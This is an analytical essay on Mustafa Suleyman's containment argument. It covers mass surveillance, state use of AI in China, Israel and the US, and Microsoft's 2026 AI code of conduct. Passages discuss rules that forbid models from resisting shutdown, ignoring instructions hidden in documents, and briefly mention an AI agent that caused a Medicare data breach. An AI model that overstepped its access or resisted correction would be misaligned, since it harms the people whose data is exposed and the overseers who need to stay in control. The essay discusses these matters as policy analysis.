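The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He considers nuclear weapons a grey ball because they proved hard to make. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed if people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

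Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one person in a million. By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

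Making people nicer would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because in many scenarios one remaining killer would be enough. He also does not think the world could give up technology in general, and believes that doing so would itself be a catastrophe. Suleyman makes a similar argument about stagnation.

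Bostrom asks what it would take to survive a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and he leaves open whether there is one to be discovered. Suleyman instead predicts what frightened governments will do. A government could need mass surveillance and never build it, since Bostrom says the political will may never appear without spectacular warnings. It could also build mass surveillance in a panic and find that it doesn't work.

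Bostrom is also more specific about which dangers surveillance could prevent. It helps most where individuals can cause mass destruction. Where states have strong incentives to attack one another, he thinks that better domestic surveillance could just as easily make matters worse, and that the remedy is effective global governance. The catastrophes Suleyman describes include automated wars between countries, which surveillance of individuals would not stop.

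To show what thorough surveillance might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Nick Bostrom thinks the danger of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is a real reason to increase surveillance powers. But he declines to give an overall verdict on mass surveillance, accepting that it could help despots survive rebellions and make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual. Because warning of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead, he considers building the surveillance system early and leaving it largely unused. He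 admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could operate it.

Suleyman, by contrast, counts such a system as one of the two disasters to avoid. He asks in chapter 12 how much social control would be appropriate to stop an engineered pandemic, so he isn't against every increase. But Bostrom is more willing to accept that extensive surveillance might be justified. He imagines the public, after the destruction of several cities, supporting the imprisonment of 100 innocent people for every real plotter. The system in the second illustration would flag 10,000 innocent people for every real plotter, and it would need that second, independent check to reduce the number to 100. Monitoring a few suppliers of dangerous materials would be less intrusive than either, and both men favour some such controls.

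### China, Israel and the United States

Governments already use AI for surveillance, so it is possible to check whether they began because they wanted to contain technology.

Suleyman's main example is China. In Scroll.in's excerpt, he writes that the country has around half of the world's billion CCTV cameras, and that its Sharp Eyes programme aimed to extend facial recognition to all public space. Police in Fujian province estimated that they held 2.5 billion facial images, and said the purpose was "controlling and managing people".

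OpenAI published more recent evidence in October 2025, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on accounts it had banned. One user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The request shows that someone wanted such a system, but it may not have been built. The proposal targeted a minority group, however, and nothing in the request concerned preventing the misuse of AI or biology.

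Beijing has long justified its surveillance of Uyghurs as counter-terrorism, pointing to attacks such as the one at Kunming railway station in 2014, which killed 31 people. Fear of violence may have played some part, alongside the wish to suppress dissent and control a minority. But the Kunming attackers used knives, not the new technologies that Suleyman worries about.

In August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call jointly reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. According to The Guardian's sources, the unit's former commander, Yossi Sariel, became convinced that mass surveillance was necessary after a wave of attacks in 2015 by young Palestinians acting alone, many of them unknown to the security services. One officer said Sariel's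 response was to track everyone, all the time.

The authorities' reasoning was very close to Suleyman's. They could not tell in advance who would attack, so they decided to watch the whole population. But the attackers' weapons were mostly simple, and the surveillance took place within a long conflict and a military occupation. Ordinary security concerns about a threat far smaller than a billion deaths were enough to prompt it.

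Microsoft, where Suleyman runs the AI division, opened a review, and in September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. He said that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. A supplier can evidently impose some limits, but Microsoft's decision made surveillance less convenient without necessarily ending it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, and sources expected it to use another provider.

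In early 2026, the American AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Pentagon officials said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and they had no interest in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the law left a large gap, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant and use AI to combine them.

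The courts have disagreed about the designations. A federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

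This shows that the government cared more about keeping its options open than about ruling out mass surveillance, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon was planning it. The government wanted control over an AI supplier so that it could use the technology freely, which is almost the opposite of containment.

### What this does to the dilemma

In all three countries, the known motives were ordinary ones, such as political control, counter-terrorism and military freedom of action. This fits chapter 11 of Suleyman's book better than chapter 12. In chapter 11, governments use new technology to tighten their grip on power because they can, even without the fear of a catastrophe.

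If states will build mass surveillance anyway, dystopia is more likely than the fear argument alone would suggest, but the dilemma is weaker as a trade-off. Suleyman presents surveillance as necessary to control technology tightly enough to prevent a catastrophe. A society that leaves AI uncontrolled may still lose its privacy, and could easily end up with both surveillance and catastrophe, since a system for following Uyghurs or recording Palestinians' phone calls would be poorly suited to finding a lone biologist.

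The three cases can't show what governments would do after a technological catastrophe, because none of them followed one. The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a closer test. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, and the NSA went on to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That supports Suleyman's prediction that fear changes what people will accept. But Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Snowden exposed it.

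Governments responded to the biological threat of COVID-19 in very different ways. Many democracies used contact-tracing apps that kept most of the data on people's own phones, and England and Wales closed theirs in 2023. China made people show a coloured health code to travel or enter buildings. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes red for more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom had planned to protest about their frozen savings. The authorities later punished five officials for it.

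## The ten steps toward containment, and what Suleyman has done since

In the last chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman sets out ten steps toward containment. He pictures them as concentric circles, starting with the people who build the technology and widening to the whole of society. The controls he proposes would apply mostly to far fewer people than Zhengzhou's health codes, which covered everyone in the city.

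1. Technical safety: an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, a legal minimum for what companies spend on safety research, and a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: outside access to AI systems, including "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails.
3. Choke points: using the few suppliers of advanced chips and other essentials to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: critics who help to build the technology, and developers who take responsibility for showing that it is safe.
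5. Businesses: companies whose structure ties profit to a social purpose.
6. Government: states that build technology themselves, license the most powerful systems, keep records of harm and tax automation.
7. Alliances: an equivalent of the nuclear treaty, and an international regulator called the AI Audit Authority.
8. Culture: developers who share their failures and are willing to hold back.
9. Movements: public pressure on everyone above.
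10. Coherence: making the other nine reinforce one another.

According to SuperSummary, Suleyman wants more than regulation because regulators move more slowly than the technology and would have to coordinate their rules worldwide.

### Who would be monitored?

Most of the enforcement would come through audits, choke points, governments and treaties. Containment includes monitoring, so each of these would involve watching somebody, and the narrow path depends on who is watched.

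Under Suleyman's plan, auditors would monitor AI laboratories. Companies already accept a mild version of this. Microsoft (2023) promised pre-release testing by independent experts for any highly capable new model it trained itself, and said it would share summaries of the results. Suleyman's audits would have to go further, because a company that chooses its own testers and summarises their findings still controls most of what outsiders learn.

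In biology, he supports SecureDNA, a non-profit programme that checks synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. He wants every DNA synthesis machine, including small benchtop models, connected to such a system. The check applies to the sequence, so nobody has to read customers' messages or track their movements. Screening would inconvenience some virologists but hardly affect anyone else.

Choke points start with a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs. But an export ban works only if someone knows where the chips end up, so monitoring spreads from makers to buyers. In December 2026, The News International (2026) reported that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, to help it enforce export curbs. Monitoring importers covers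 many more companies, but still not the general public.

A government licensing scheme with a high threshold would cover only a few large companies. A low threshold would also cover students and hobbyists, whom officials could find only by inspecting private computers. Suleyman's proposal to record harms is less intrusive. Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach much sooner if developers had been required to report incidents promptly, although OpenAI itself took about two months to notice it.

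Treaty inspectors would mainly watch governments and large data centres. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors visit sites that handle nuclear material and leave ordinary citizens alone. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But it is much harder to tell from outside what they are computing, so inspectors would need access to their records or special hardware on their chips.

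### Can the monitoring stay narrow?

Suleyman's own proposals suggest that controlling technology tightly enough to prevent a catastrophe doesn't yet require mass surveillance, contrary to the premise of his dilemma. Watching laboratories, chip buyers and DNA suppliers is very different from recording millions of phone calls, and it is better aimed at the danger.

Oversight works because the most dangerous capabilities still need scarce resources, but Suleyman's central argument is that such resources get cheaper. Suppose training a dangerous model costs $100 million today and the cost falls tenfold every year. After three years it would cost $100,000, and a regulator who once watched a dozen companies would have to watch any small business that could borrow that much. Models that anyone can download are even harder to oversee, because once copies are on thousands of computers, an auditor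 has no laboratory to visit. Attackers were already using cheap open models in the autumn of 2026.

According to SuperSummary, Suleyman judges how hard a technology is to contain partly by asking whether it is general or specific, how fast it is becoming cheaper and simpler, whether it acts autonomously, and whether it favours attack or defence. AI does badly on nearly every question. DNA synthesis does fairly well because it is a specific process that needs a physical machine, and the manufacturer can build the screening in. A killer could hack a machine or build one, but that is much harder than downloading a file.

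Narrow monitoring can therefore last for the most advanced AI, which will probably always be expensive, but not for any fixed level of capability. Suleyman himself expects only a temporary and partial slowdown, according to Issues in Science and Technology. He draws on the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose plan for biosecurity is to delay, detect and defend. Delay helps if hospitals use the time to fix their software and governments use it to prepare vaccines. Otherwise, they will face the same dilemma a few years later.

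### Walking the path forever

Suleyman writes that the narrow path "must be walked forever from here on out", and that a single misstep is enough to fall into the abyss. Taken literally, this is almost a prediction of failure. Cutting the yearly risk in the earlier example from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the total risk over a century from about 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. That is still alarming, and over a thousand years the total would again reach about 63 per cent.

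If containment must last forever, any constant risk of failure is too high. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance of ever failing is only about 18 per cent. Safety measures would have to keep improving faster than the dangerous tools get cheaper, which would be hard for the slow regulators Suleyman describes.

Suleyman's warning about a single misstep is also too pessimistic about some failures. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, and East Germany's police state collapsed within months in 1989. A society can sometimes reverse mass surveillance, although Suleyman thinks AI would make this harder. No society could undo a pandemic that killed a billion people. This difference is a reason to accept a small, reversible loss of privacy where it greatly reduces an irreversible danger.

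### The missing "we" and the Apollo programme

Mitcham and Fuchs find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" in many of the proposals. One complaint is that "we" in the final chapter can mean the book's two writers, AI researchers, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman himself admits that there is "no functional 'we'" to fix what technology breaks, and he proposes building one.

That is more an aspiration than an answer, but countries can cooperate without becoming a "we". Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, despite having little else in common. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were available. It is encouraging that only a few companies make the most advanced AI, but the lack of a substitute for it matters more.

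Mitcham and Fuchs also object to the comparison with Apollo, borrowing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. Money and engineers can solve the first kind of problem, but people disagree about what would count as solving the second. In Suleyman's defence, some safety work is engineering, such as DNA screening or an off switch that works, and he leaves the politics to his other steps. But Apollo had a clear end point, and safety work has to go on forever. Like public health, it needs steady funding long after the excitement has gone.

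### Nation-states or something larger?

Khooshabeh and Underwood, who want containment to be international, argue that states compete because of an international order that people can change, and that governments could choose détente instead.

The best reply is that even an international agreement would depend on states, because they have the inspectors, courts and police. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, but this reply doesn't explain why rivals would sign.

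According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that democracies start by seeking agreements with authoritarian states that serve everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Neither the US nor China would gain from a terrorist releasing a plague, so this should be easier to agree on than limits on the AI they both want. Verification would still be difficult. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly continued its weapons programme, which was the source of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

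### A builder who warns

Critics can also object that Suleyman is paid to build the technology he warns against. In November 2025 he announced a new Microsoft team to work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) said the move signalled Microsoft's intent to catch up in "an expensive and crowded race", after a new deal with OpenAI. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn (2025) that companies should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us". In 2026 he launched seven Microsoft models at once, and TechRadar reports that he presented them as part of the same humanist project.

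His answer is his fourth step, that "credible critics must become practitioners." People who build AI do know things that outsiders don't, and his warnings aren't false just because he profits from it. But the step is convenient for him because it gives the most authority to the people with the most money at stake and discounts academics and campaigners who might want to stop the work altogether.

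His career also offers little encouragement for the fifth step, reforming companies. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure but never got one. Suleyman then co-founded Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a social purpose as well as profit. In 2024 he and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, a conventional corporation. If someone this committed to the idea couldn't make it last, other founders will probably struggle too.

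The conflict of interest matters most when a proposal would help Microsoft. Licences and audits cost a giant company relatively little, and a company trying to catch up would gain if the leaders slowed down. The limits he accepts for his own models are therefore better evidence of his sincerity than the limits he recommends to others, though his recommendations may still be good ideas.

### Humanist superintelligence

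In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says he wants to build AI that serves people, remains under human control and has "real restrictions on autonomy". He wants systems that tend to specialise in one domain, because he thinks they are easier to contain. His example is a Microsoft system that scored 85 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, on which he says doctors score about 20 per cent at most.

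Specialisation helps with the gorilla problem, since a program that only diagnoses illness is unlikely to take over anything, but it does much less to prevent misuse. As Suleyman noted when discussing omni-use technology, a system for discovering antibiotics can also find toxins, and that system is already specialised. In the essay, Suleyman also promises everyone a general-purpose AI companion that helps people learn, get things done and feel supported.

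Suleyman writes that no developer, researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone can guarantee that superintelligence is safe. He also describes a collective action problem, in which less safe systems may develop faster. In an interview for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". A month later, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*, he pledged that development would stop if AI systems began to threaten humanity.

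### The 2026 code of conduct

On 14 September 2026, Suleyman set out more specific limits in a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. He described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

Microsoft's central rule for its AI models is obedience. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists prohibitions that no customer can override, including bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Models may not expand their own goals, and any AI system they delegate work to must follow rules at least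 as strict.

Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains how the code would work in practice. It ranks above the policies of the businesses that deploy a model, which rank above the wishes of individual users. Web pages, files and other AI systems have no authority by default, so a model should ignore instructions hidden in a document. A model working alone needs an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past it without new permission. A model should fail a task rather than seriously violate the code to finish it.

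These are sensible rules for agents like the one that caused the Medicare breach, but they don't provide a way to prevent such behaviour. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls the code a north star, not a guarantee of how models perform today. The company was not yet using the code in training, and planned a revised version for the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027.

The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not those from other companies that Microsoft uses or hosts. A customer could use one Microsoft product whose model follows these rules and another whose model doesn't.

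Of the ten steps, the code mostly covers the first, technical safety. Its duty to obey a shutdown order turns that step's off switch into a rule of behaviour. The ban on hiding actions from human auditors would help with the second step, but auditors still need a legal right of access, and the code does not replace outside governance. Its preference for failing safely fits the culture of caution, and the six-week public consultation gave outsiders a small say. Choke points, licences and treaties, three of the four enforcement measures, do not belong in a document about how models should behave, and a company cannot impose them on its rivals.

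Suleyman did call for more action on audits. "Now's the time for coordination," he told Herrera, which he said meant telling "responsible third parties" how capable models are. He also listed the obstacles: companies would have to find a neutral third party, agree on what evaluators inside a laboratory would do and when they would start, and settle the details with regulators. He would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.

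Other companies were more concrete. Amodei had just promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. In November, the AI writer Zvi (2026) referred in *AI #195* to OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders then proposed an agreement among laboratories to limit how intelligent AI can get, with safeguards before each increase. The proposal begins to create a "we", though only among a small group of competitors. Herrera notes that nobody has explained how such a pact would be monitored, and that executives think it would need government consent to avoid breaking US antitrust law.

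In the same interview, Suleyman dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame". There are good reasons to distrust such numbers, but in the book Suleyman insisted that even a slim chance of catastrophe needs urgent attention, and he complained about elites who play down bad news.

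### "If we can't align it"

On 30 November 2026, Suleyman gave his clearest statement yet about stopping. Asked how companies should keep AI aligned with human well-being, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that in that case companies should stop entirely. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* in The News International reported his comments the next day.

This goes further than the book, where he was more worried about the stagnation that would follow a general halt. The two positions are compatible, since refusing to build one kind of AI is not a general halt. But he doesn't say how to decide when alignment has failed, or who would judge. In 2025 he said that nobody could yet guarantee that superintelligence was safe, so his rule, read strictly, would already forbid building it. He would presumably reply that humanist superintelligence is different and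 safer, but then Microsoft would be judging the safety of its own product.

### What "containment" means now

In the book, containing a technology includes stopping it from spreading. In the 2025 essay, Suleyman uses "contain" to mean "secure and control", and he wants to contain an AI system that keeps getting smarter. The code of conduct continues this shift from stopping spread to controlling the system, because it limits what a model may do but doesn't restrict who else may build one.

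The essay still uses the older meaning of containment as well. It calls for containment by every laboratory, start-up and government, "in perpetuity", and mentions "bad actors" and "crazy garage tinkerers" as a further problem. But it offers no plan for the tinkerers, who made the dilemma so hard because a government could find them only by watching everyone.

The state also has a smaller role in the essay. Governments appear as partners in coordination, alongside companies and regulators, and no longer as fragile institutions that AI might break or turn into tyrannies. The essay never mentions surveillance, and mass surveillance isn't among the red lines that Gibson lists. The omission doesn't prove that Suleyman has changed his mind, because an executive writing about his company's products has less reason to discuss the fate of the nation-state than someone writing a book about it.

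Suleyman's case still has a gap, because a model that never resists its operators reduces the risk of rogue AI but would also suit a government that wanted to read everyone's messages. Microsoft relied on its customer terms when it acted against the Israeli military unit, and a more obedient model could not have replaced those terms.
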